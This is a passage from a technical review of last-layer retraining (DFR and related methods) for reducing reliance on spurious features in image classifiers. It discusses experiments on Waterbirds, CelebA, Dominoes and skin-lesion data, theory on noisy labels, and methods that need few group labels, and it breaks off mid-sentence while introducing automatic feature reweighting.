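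Leaving out the L1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. As one would expect, the drop was larger on Waterbirds, which had the smaller subset. In another experiment with tens of thousands of held-out images, Kirichenko and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

The result of an unpenalized fit also depends on when training stops. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers by gradient descent without a penalty, which in theory approaches the max-margin classifier. The layers still had not reached that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

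### Choosing the penalty with half of the validation set

Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation images both to fit the layer and to choose C. The same images can't be used for both at once, so they split the validation set in half at random. They draw a balanced subset from one half and fit a classifier for each of seven values of C (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01). They keep the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then return to the whole validation set for the ten final fits with that value, so tuning doesn't reduce the data available for the final classifier.

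On Waterbirds, each half contains about 66 waterbirds on land. The tuning fits therefore use around 260 images, and a single image in the scoring half changes that group's accuracy by 1.5 points. At 92% accuracy the standard error is about 3.3 points, so chance strongly affects which penalty strength is selected. The public script makes this slightly worse because by default it uses a single random split and picks the weakest penalty when several values tie. Averaging the scores over several splits requires only a few more small fits, and the script's tuning function already has a parameter for this.

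The refit also weakens the penalty relative to the loss. C multiplies a loss summed over images, so a C chosen on 260 images gives the loss about twice as much weight on 532. This is about one step in the list of seven values for C, which is small compared with the noise in choosing C.

### Averaging over random subsets

A balanced subset discards most of the validation set. On Waterbirds, each subset contains all 266 waterbirds and a random 266 of the 933 landbirds, and ten subsets together include about 96% of the landbirds. On CelebA, one subset contains only 2% of the non-blond women, and ten subsets together include about 19% of them.

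Averaging should therefore matter more on CelebA, and it did raise worst-group accuracy more there, from 85% for a single fit to 88.6% for the average of three. Further fits added little. The averaged layer is less sparse than any of the ten individual fits, because a feature keeps some weight if any fit used it.

### Why reusing the training images works worse

With group labels for the training set, one could draw the balanced subset from it and save the validation set for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, and also tried it with a feature extractor trained without the minority groups (on CelebA, the blond men). Both versions use a balanced subset of 224 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

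| Images for the last layer | Images for the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Full training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Training set | Full training set | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training set | Training set without minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% |

The CelebA results are the clearest evidence that the retraining images should be new to the feature extractor. Retraining on reused training images scored 7.6 points lower than retraining on validation images, despite using more than seven times as many images. The gap disappeared when the extractor had not been trained on the blond men.

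Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the features between training images and new ones. The extractor may have memorized a training image of a waterbird on land, so that the image's features signal "waterbird" for reasons that don't carry over to other images. Suppose one feature is +1 for every memorized waterbird, −1 for every memorized landbird, and random for new images. A last layer fitted to the training images will rely on this feature, because it is always right on those images, and will then fail on the test set. On held-out images the feature is random, so the fit gives it little or no weight. When the team plotted the features along their two main directions of variation, the minority groups of Waterbirds covered the same area in held-out and test data, but the reused training images covered a different area.

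On Waterbirds, the scores support this explanation less than the plot does. The two versions that draw on the training set scored about the same, 90.2% and 89.9%, although the extractor had seen the minority images in only one of them. The validation set may score higher mostly because it allows 532 images instead of 224. An extractor trained without the minority groups might also have slightly worse features, which would hide some of the benefit of using images it had not seen.

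Hill and colleagues tested a related idea, that training compresses the features of each label toward a single point while the features of held-out images stay spread out. They measured the spread within each label relative to the distance between labels. On all four datasets, training and held-out images had values within a factor of ten of each other, and the training value did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of steps. This is evidence against a general collapse, but not much evidence about the minority images, which make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set and 0.9% of CelebA's and so hardly affect the measurement.

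Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a group-balanced validation set and using it both to tune and to fit the last layer. If no new images are available, one option, based on the bottom row of the table, is to set the minority groups aside before training the network, but this requires knowing the groups in advance.

### Balance matters more than holding data out

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced across groups than the training data, and that it did harm when they were worse balanced. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the total amounts of data fixed and the labels balanced. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to the training data of the network that was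 not retrained. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained layer closely followed that of a whole network trained at the same balance, with an average correlation above 0.9.

How the data is balanced also matters. DFR subsamples the groups to equal size. Reweighting keeps every image, but on CelebA's validation set it requires drawing each blond man about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on Waterbirds but only 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR.

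They fitted the layers in that comparison by gradient descent, without DFR's penalty or averaging, so the methods differed in more than one way. But DFR still reached 86.0% on CelebA without its L1 penalty, and 85% with a single fit instead of averaging, so neither the penalty nor averaging explains much of a 20-point gap. Memorization probably explains much of it, as in large networks trained with reweighting. A layer with 2,048 weights can fit 182 blond men individually and still use gender to classify the other faces.

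A balanced subset requires images from every group, but some datasets have no images from one or more groups. In the chest X-ray collection that Izmailov and colleagues used, no healthy patient was known to have a chest drain. They retrained the last layer on all the validation images without balancing them, and the AUC for the harder group of patients rose only from 0.688 to 0.716.

### Which network to start from, and how much of it to retrain

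DFR reaches similar worst-group accuracy from very different base networks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight versions on Waterbirds with different learning rates, penalties, batch sizes and image augmentation (random crops and flips). Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. The network with the lowest accuracy before DFR reached 88.0%, and the one with the highest reached only 89.5%, so a base network's own worst-group accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing one. On CelebA, four versions reached between 85.6% and 88.3% after DFR.

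The remaining five-point range on Waterbirds still matters when comparing methods, because it is more than three times DFR's lead over group DRO. In three of the four pairs of networks that differed only in augmentation, the network with augmentation did better.

Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR after each training epoch and found that five epochs were enough to come close to the best worst-group accuracy on every dataset. Training longer left worst-group accuracy after DFR roughly constant, even where it made the original last layer worse. DFR therefore does not need early stopping, which group DRO depends on heavily.

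The base network needs good features, and on a small dataset these come largely from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random parameters, DFR reached 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, and 85.0% on CelebA, which has more than 160,000. With ImageNet features and no fine-tuning, it reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA.

To test whether replacing more than one layer works better, the team reinitialized different parts of the network and trained them on the balanced validation data.

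| Part retrained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred images can't replace what the lower layers learned from the full training set. Even fine-tuning an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each.

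### Earlier and parallel work

Kang, Xie and colleagues had already retrained a classifier on frozen features in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), for datasets in which some labels are much rarer than others. One of their methods, classifier re-training (cRT), fits a new last layer to the training images while drawing each label equally often. DFR balances groups instead of labels, does so by discarding images instead of drawing some more often, uses held-out images, and adds the L1 penalty and the averaging. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, cRT had a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as standard training, and 52.9% on CelebA. Balancing groups instead of labels, with everything else unchanged, raised these accuracies only to 76.5% and 56.1%, so most of DFR's advantage comes from the other differences.

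Kang and colleagues' second method, learnable weight scaling (LWS), keeps the old last layer and learns one multiplier per label. It can make "waterbird" more likely overall but can't correct a layer that gives the background twice the weight of the bird. If the two labels have opposite weights, any positive multipliers leave that ratio unchanged. LWS scored 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA.

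Menon, Rawat and Kumar had a goal closer to DFR's in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation: Friend or Foe?* (2020). They tried to correct errors on subgroups, either by retraining the classifier or by moving the threshold at which it switches between labels. But they used part of the training data for this, and doing the same with DFR lowered its score on CelebA by 7.6 points.

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022), concurrent with and independent of the work by Kirichenko and colleagues, also reports that standard training produces features good enough for a new linear classifier. It deals with domain generalization, where the test images come from a source absent from training, so it calls retraining the last layer on the test domain "cheating" and does this only to show how well a linear classifier could do with those features. The paper's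 own method, DARE, estimates the mean and covariance of each training domain's features, uses them to whiten those features, and applies an approximate version of this to the new domain without using its labels. DFR can use labeled examples of the groups it will be tested on because those groups already exist when someone collects the held-out data.

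## Using the retrained layer to test what a representation contains

Last-layer retraining can also test what a representation contains. The new linear layer can only combine the numbers that the frozen feature extractor outputs, so if it does well on every Waterbirds group, those numbers must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on both kinds of background. The core feature is then called linearly decodable. Researchers use this test to judge whether a classifier fails because its representation lacks the core feature or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

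### What a decoding score can establish

For a feature extractor φ, the quantity of interest is the best worst-group accuracy that any linear layer could reach:

$$D(\phi) = \max_{w,\,b}\; \min_{g}\; \text{acc}_g\big(w \cdot \phi(x) + b\big)$$

DFR estimates this by fitting a layer to a few hundred balanced images and scoring it on the test set. Apart from sampling error, the score can fall below D(φ) but can't exceed it. A high score is therefore good evidence that the core feature is decodable, but a low score has several possible explanations. There may be too few images to find the right weights, or the fitting method may favor the wrong ones. Holstege and colleagues, for example, raised DFR's score on Waterbirds by whitening, without changing the network. The features may also hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If two features had the same sign for every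 waterbird and opposite signs for every landbird, together they would determine each bird's type, but no weighted sum of the two could separate the types.

A high score does not show that the original classifier used the core feature, because the retrained layer can decode the feature just as well if the original last layer gave it a weight of zero. It also does not show that the network learned the feature from the biased data, because the network may have already learned it in pretraining.

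The retraining images must also break the correlation. Hill and colleagues found no clear gain from retraining on held-out data as skewed as the training data. A low score after retraining on such data is weak evidence about the features, because the new layer, like the old one, is trained on images whose background predicts the label.

### Taking the background away

Unlike the decoding test, which changes only the last layer, the gray-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues changes the images and keeps the network fixed. The table gives worst-group accuracies for all four kinds of training images they used. With gray backgrounds, only two groups remain, one for each type of bird.

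| Training images | Ordinary test images | Gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, so the background alone was enough to classify every training image. It still recognized birds on a gray background almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Its 38.4% on ordinary images therefore doesn't mean it couldn't recognize the birds.

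The network in the last row was fine-tuned only on images with gray backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds. But its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 75.2%, about the same as for the network trained on the standard 95% correlation. Apparently, unfamiliar backgrounds or associations left over from pretraining can lower worst-group accuracy as much as the correlation itself.

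Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. If every background matches its bird, the networks trained on the two tasks are effectively two runs of the same training, because the labels "waterbird" and "water" apply to the same images. The network trained to classify birds reached 94.0% worst-group accuracy on birds without backgrounds, and the one trained to classify backgrounds reached 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. On images with both, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds. This kind of training seems to leave both features in the network without giving either consistent priority.

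Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a Waterbirds network's score for a complete image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. One would expect this if the network computes the two features almost independently and adds them in the last layer.

### Decoding the core feature from networks that never use it

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so these results can't show which features the networks learned from the biased data and which they already had. For the Dominoes datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random parameters. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a handwritten 7 or 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or truck in MNIST-CIFAR.

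When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top digit, and worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. Blanking the top half of a test image may not stop the network from using it, because a blank looks more like a 1, which has few white pixels, than like a 0. The team therefore fitted a new last layer to group-balanced images. With a correlation of 95% or 99%, this layer decoded the core feature almost as well as a network trained and tested with the top half blank, which served as an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. At 100%, decoding still worked well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but failed on MNIST-CIFAR.

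A control experiment weakens the evidence from the results at 100% correlation. The team trained networks on the top digit alone and then fitted a last layer to the complete images. The core feature was absent from the networks' original training data, but worst-group accuracy still reached 92.5% on MNIST-MNIST and 92.1% on MNIST-Fashion. On MNIST-CIFAR it was only 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Features that detect strokes in a 0 or 1 evidently also help to tell a coat from a dress. At 100% correlation, the networks trained on complete images clearly beat this control only on MNIST-MNIST, with about 99% against 92%, so a high decoding score on MNIST-Fashion at that level is no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoding beat the control on all three versions, so those networks did learn the core feature from biased data.

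The same team varied the correlation in finer steps on ColorMNIST, where the label is one of five pairs of digits and each pair has a usual color. They again trained a small network from scratch.

| Digits in their usual color | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not retrained |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
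| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When the correlation is 95% or weaker, most of the accuracy loss comes from the last layer, since retraining it brings accuracy to within three points of that reached without a correlation. At 99.5% and above, retraining leaves a gap of 14 to 17 points. The table has no row for a network trained only in its last layer, which might also do fairly well on shapes as simple as digits.

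### Does group DRO learn better features?

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even in networks that had fitted every training image. The decoding test can show whether group DRO improved the features or only the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with and without group DRO, then retrained every last layer in the same way.

| Training method on Waterbirds | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
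|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Before retraining, group DRO led ERM by almost 22 points. Afterward it trailed by about one point, which is within the sampling error for a group of 642 images. If anything, the comparison favored group DRO, because the team chose its learning rate, penalty and group-size adjustment by worst-group validation accuracy and didn't tune ERM for the worst group.

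The same pattern held for reweighting the groups or the labels. On all the datasets tested, including text, satellite images and chest X-rays, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Except on the satellite dataset, DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. The satellite dataset's validation images are newer than its training images, so retraining also adapts the layer to newer images.

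Many networks trained with group DRO did poorly if training ran to the end, but retraining the last layer recovered much of their accuracy. Long training had damaged mostly the last layer and left the features usable.

### Networks that never trained on the benchmark

The Waterbirds comparison should be read against a simple control. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and, without fine-tuning it, fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation images. This model reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. The table compares it with other networks, including ConvNeXt models, a newer and larger family. The ResNet-50 result on CelebA comes from Kirichenko and colleagues.

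| Network and pretraining data | Dataset | Retrained layer, no fine-tuning | Retrained layer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | Waterbirds | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | CelebA | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| ConvNeXt XLarge, ImageNet-22k | CelebA | 88.3% | 92.2% (best of any network) |

ImageNet-1k, the usual image collection, has 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-22k has about 22,000, including many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the larger network on Waterbirds added 0.3 points, or about two of the 642 images in a waterbird group, so its ability to recognize the birds came almost entirely from pretraining.

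This weakens the evidence that Waterbirds provides about group DRO. The retrained ERM and group DRO networks scored 91.1% and 90.0%, within three points of a network trained with neither method. If neither method can improve the features much, the two can hardly differ much in the features they produce. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Their conclusion about group DRO is better supported by the other datasets, where fine-tuning improved the decoding score of every network they tried.

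CelebA gives better evidence than Waterbirds that standard training can learn a core feature from biased data, because fine-tuning ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points with the same retraining images. The CelebA network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without blond men also supports this. Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%, although they used more images than were used to retrain the layer on pretrained features, which scored 73.1%. The corresponding Waterbirds network improved from 31.9% to 89.9%, but pretrained features alone give 88.2% on that benchmark.

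### Decoding the background

Izmailov and colleagues fit the new layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label, a method they call s-DFR. On Waterbirds networks trained without image augmentation, s-DFR identified the background with 91.4% worst-group accuracy, about as well as DFR identifies the bird. A representation can therefore contain good core features and still contain the background.

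Fine-tuning on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many networks as they learned to classify hair color, but those networks still did badly on blond men before last-layer retraining. How well a spurious feature can be decoded is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on it.

Small differences in this score are also hard to interpret. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blanking a random block of each training image makes a network rely more on the background, because the block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole scene. This explanation is plausible, but they cite a rise in background decoding from 91.4% to 91.8%, which is no larger than the variation between their runs.

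### How a strong correlation can suppress the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the last layer's weights, not the features. They accept that the features can be improved, and that earlier researchers built datasets on which networks fail to represent some predictive features. The disagreement is mostly about how often real data resemble those datasets.

Qiu and colleagues calculate how much a spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a share λ of the training examples, and the network has already learned to predict from it with the right confidence. It then gives the correct label a probability of λ on matched examples and 1 − λ on the others. What drives further learning is the remaining error, the gap between that probability and 1. Its average is

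$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without a usable spurious feature, the network would start at a probability of 0.5 for every example, and the average error would be 0.5. The spurious feature thus multiplies the learning signal for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19 for a correlation of 95%, 0.04 for 99% and zero for 100%.

The formula assumes two labels and a network that learns the spurious feature completely before it starts on the core feature, so it doesn't apply exactly to the image datasets. But it fits their general pattern. Decoding works well at 95% correlation and gets worse close to 100%, especially when the core feature is hard to learn. A pretrained network that already recognizes the birds can avoid this problem because it doesn't need to learn them from Waterbirds.

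Qiu and colleagues found that the core and spurious features sit in largely separate neurons, which supports the other side. They checked this in image networks by fitting one last layer to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, and few neurons had large weights in both. However, their synthetic data keep the two features completely separate, and they acknowledge that real features may overlap. The separation may also change during training. In Colored MNIST experiments, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that almost all neurons responding mainly to the label continued to do so after the first few iterations, while neurons responding mainly to the color often did not.

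### Noisy labels can make fine-tuning harmful

Another objection concerns how reliably the core feature predicts the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, study a linear network with one hidden layer. In their model, the label equals the core signal plus noise with variance η²_core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η²_spu. The predictor with the lowest training error mixes the two and gives the core signal the share

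$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

The less noisy feature gets the larger share. Retraining may not undo this mixing, as an extreme case with a single learned feature shows. If the core noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the spurious noise 2, then α is 0.8, and the learned feature is 0.8 parts core and 0.2 parts spurious. On new data without the correlation, the spurious part is only noise. A new last layer can restore the core signal to full strength by multiplying the feature by 1.25, but the spurious part then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which raises the squared error to 1.25 times the lowest possible.

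If the noise levels are swapped, α is 0.2. Fully restoring the core signal now means multiplying by 5, and the squared error rises to five times the minimum. The best layer would restore only part of the signal, but its error would still be above the minimum. Ye and colleagues prove that when core noise is lower than spurious noise, the error after long training is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the minimum, the same factor as in the first case. They also prove that when core noise is higher, the error stays above the minimum however long training runs.

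They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the labels in the training and retraining images and left the test labels unchanged. Their method, Freeze then Train, keeps a quarter of the features as a frozen summary of the pretrained ones and fine-tunes the rest. All scores in the table are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining.

| Labels flipped | Pretrained features only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Freeze then Train |
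|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

When the team fitted the last layer on pretrained features to equally noisy labels, its accuracy hardly changed. Noise in the retraining labels therefore can't explain why the fine-tuned network lost more than seven points, so fine-tuning on noisy labels must have made the features worse. Once the noise reached 6%, just above the 5% of birds on the wrong background, fine-tuning did more harm than good, as the theory predicts.

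The team removed images from CelebA to make gender a much better predictor of hair color than in the standard dataset. On this version, the gain from fine-tuning fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 as the noise rose to 10%. On Dominoes, the effect of fine-tuning a pretrained network ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half of the image was noisier.

These scores aren't comparable with the others in this section because Ye and colleagues used only two groups, one for each background. They did this because flipped labels would put images in the wrong groups. But this measure can hide a complete failure on one label. CVaR-DRO, a method in their comparison that concentrates on misclassified examples, scored 77.8% at every noise level from 6% up. Landbirds make up the same share of the test set, so the classifier was probably classifying every bird as a landbird, which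 would give it a worst-group accuracy of zero with four groups.

Defenders of standard training can reply that the usual benchmarks are favorable cases under the theory, because their core features are less noisy than their spurious ones. Ye and colleagues say so themselves about Waterbirds, where they put the core noise at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%. The mislabeled songbirds are an exception to the 0%, but a network can learn such consistent errors. On standard CelebA, predicting hair color from gender alone gives the wrong answer for 45% of the training images, and the share with wrong hair labels is probably far smaller. The objection to standard training matters more when labels are uncertain and the shortcut is very reliable, as when experts dispute a diagnosis but the hospital is obvious from the image.

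### What the retrained layer still uses

A high worst-group score doesn't show that the new layer ignores the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* using ISIC, a collection of skin images labeled benign or malignant. In their training data, 46% of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do. They created the missing group of malignant images with patches by pasting patches onto 60 images for validation and 479 for testing.

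| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on benign images without a patch, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition is 77.7%.

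They then looked at activation maps, which show where in an image a feature responds. Some features responded to the patch or the edge of the picture, and the new layer gave these a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise, and the new layer kept some of these. A linear layer can't separate the core and spurious information within such a feature, although it may be able to use other features to cancel the spurious part.

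Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate and that the skin results may not carry over to other datasets. On average, 96% of the weights were zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, but a zero weight doesn't show that a feature is spurious, because an L1 penalty also removes useful features that duplicate others.

The group accuracies raise a further doubt, because the new layer was almost 13 points more accurate on malignant images with patches than on those without. If it still took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse on the images with patches. One possible reason for the higher accuracy is that pasted patches look different from photographed ones. Every patch on a malignant image in the retraining data was pasted, so the layer could have learned to recognize the pasting, which would still be a shortcut, but one that the experimenters introduced.

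Their Waterbirds results give simpler evidence that some reliance on the background remains. Before retraining, accuracy on landbirds was 13.1 points lower on water than on land, and accuracy on waterbirds was 23.7 points lower on land than on water. Afterward the gaps were 4.2 and 2.5 points. The first is nearly six standard errors from zero and the second about two. One background being harder can't explain both gaps, because the model classifies each type of bird less accurately on the background associated with the other.

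Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. When objects were pasted onto random backgrounds, a last layer fitted to ordinary images predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for one fitted to images with random backgrounds. Retraining also only partly reduces reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so most of the preference for texture seems to lie in the features.

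The two sides are partly defending different claims. Kirichenko and colleagues set out to show that retraining is sufficient to match group DRO on the worst group, and it is. Le and colleagues require predictions to be independent of the spurious feature, which retraining doesn't achieve. They leave open whether this is because logistic regression picks the wrong features or because the network never learned clean ones. Holstege and colleagues' work on whitening makes the first possibility worth testing before retraining the whole network.

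### Controls for a decoding test

1. Fit the same kind of layer, with the same images and tuning, to the network as it was before fine-tuning. Only the gain over this score can count as something the network learned from the biased data.
2. For a network trained from scratch, use an untrained network and one trained on the spurious feature alone as the baselines.
3. Train a reference network on data without the correlation. A decoding score of 80% means one thing if the reference scores 82% and another if it scores 95%.
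4. Retrain on group-balanced images that the extractor has never seen, and report how many there are in each group. Give every network in a comparison the same images.
5. If the score is low, try more images, another penalty and whitened features before concluding that the core feature is missing.
6. Report the accuracy of every group defined by label and spurious feature, before and after retraining. The gap between backgrounds within one label is a direct sign of remaining reliance.
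7. Measure reliance separately by changing the background behind the same object and counting how many predictions change. Decoding the spurious feature can't replace this. If the changed images are composites, check that the pasting doesn't give away the label.
8. Have people relabel a sample of the training images, and compare the error rate with how often the spurious feature points to the wrong label. If the labels are the less reliable of the two, fine-tuning may have damaged the features.
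9. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and training settings, because settings alone can move the score after DFR by up to five points on Waterbirds.

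## Retraining with few or no group labels

DFR works only if someone has recorded the spurious feature for the held-out images. On CelebA, finding the 182 blond men in the validation set means checking the gender of all 3,056 people labeled blond. On a new dataset, people may not know which feature to record. Several methods therefore train a new linear layer on frozen features, as DFR does, because this takes little compute, but they choose or weight the held-out images without knowing their groups.

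### Balancing the labels

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested the simplest replacement, class-balanced retraining, which samples each class equally often from the held-out images. They fixed the penalty on squared weights in advance, so they needed no group labels for tuning either. The table gives worst-group accuracies when half of each validation set is used as the held-out data.

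| How they drew the held-out images | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced (their version of DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds but scored 13 points lower than DFR on CelebA. The group counts in the two validation sets explain most of this difference between the benchmarks.

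| Group | As collected | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 38.9% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 38.9% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Non-blond women | 43.0% | 25.4% | 25% |
| Non-blond men | 41.7% | 24.6% | 25% |
| Blond women | 14.5% | 47.0% | 25% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% |

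Half of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation set is on the wrong background, so balancing the labels also balances the groups. This makes class-balanced retraining nearly the same method as DFR. On CelebA, class balancing triples the share of blond men, but only to 3%. MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

A few minority images can still help a lot. LaBonte and colleagues took group-balanced sets and replaced some of the worst group with other images of the same label. On CelebA, the set always had 368 images, so cutting the blond men from 92 to 23 raised the blond women from 92 to 161. Averaged over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group images gave 67% of the total gain over standard training. Part of that gain comes from the label balance, which the replacements didn't change.

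### Selecting images on which two networks disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from the same paper, tries to find the rare images. Its best version overall has four steps:

1. Train a network and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both on the held-out images and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Select the images with the largest differences and have people label only those.
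4. Fine-tune the last layer on these images, starting from its old weights and drawing each label equally often.

The selected set can be as small as 20 images, which is why SELF adjusts the old weights instead of fitting 2,048 new ones. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the finished network gives "waterbird" a probability of p and the early copy gives it q, the divergence is

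$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The disagreement is 0.02 for a waterbird on water with p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, and 0.75 for a waterbird on land with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, so SELF would select the second image first. The early copy has typically learned little beyond the background, while the finished network also uses the bird, and the two disagree most where these cues conflict. LaBonte and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that disagreement is greater on minority examples regardless of which network relies more on the spurious feature. Covering both cases matters for CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during training.

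They compared this rule with other ways of selecting the images. The dropout version compares the finished network's outputs with those it gives when some of the last layer's inputs are randomly switched off.

| How SELF selects images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1 ± 1.9% | 80.2 ± 6.4% |
| Largest loss under the finished network | 92.6 ± 0.8% | 83.0 ± 6.1% |
| Disagreement with the early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 0.9% |
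| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5% | 85.7 ± 1.6% |

On CelebA, random selection scored 6.5 points higher than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, so much of SELF's gain there may come from lightly adjusting the existing last layer on a small balanced sample. Choosing images by disagreement adds another four to six points, but this is weak evidence of higher accuracy because each method was run only three times and random selection had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Disagreement does make the results much more consistent from run to run.

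Selecting examples by their loss can also do worse than selecting them at random. On CivilComments, selection by loss scored 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for random selection and 79.1% for selection by disagreement with the early copy. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the examples with high loss are the hardest or noisiest ones, while those the two models disagree on are the uncertain ones.

### Weighting images by how badly the network predicts them

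Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps every held-out image and gives more weight to those the network gets wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, a different team from the Qiu, Kuang and Goel of *Complexity Matters*, train a network on 80% of the training set until it has converged. They then run it on the other 20% and record the probability p̂ that it gives to each image's correct label. Image i receives the weight

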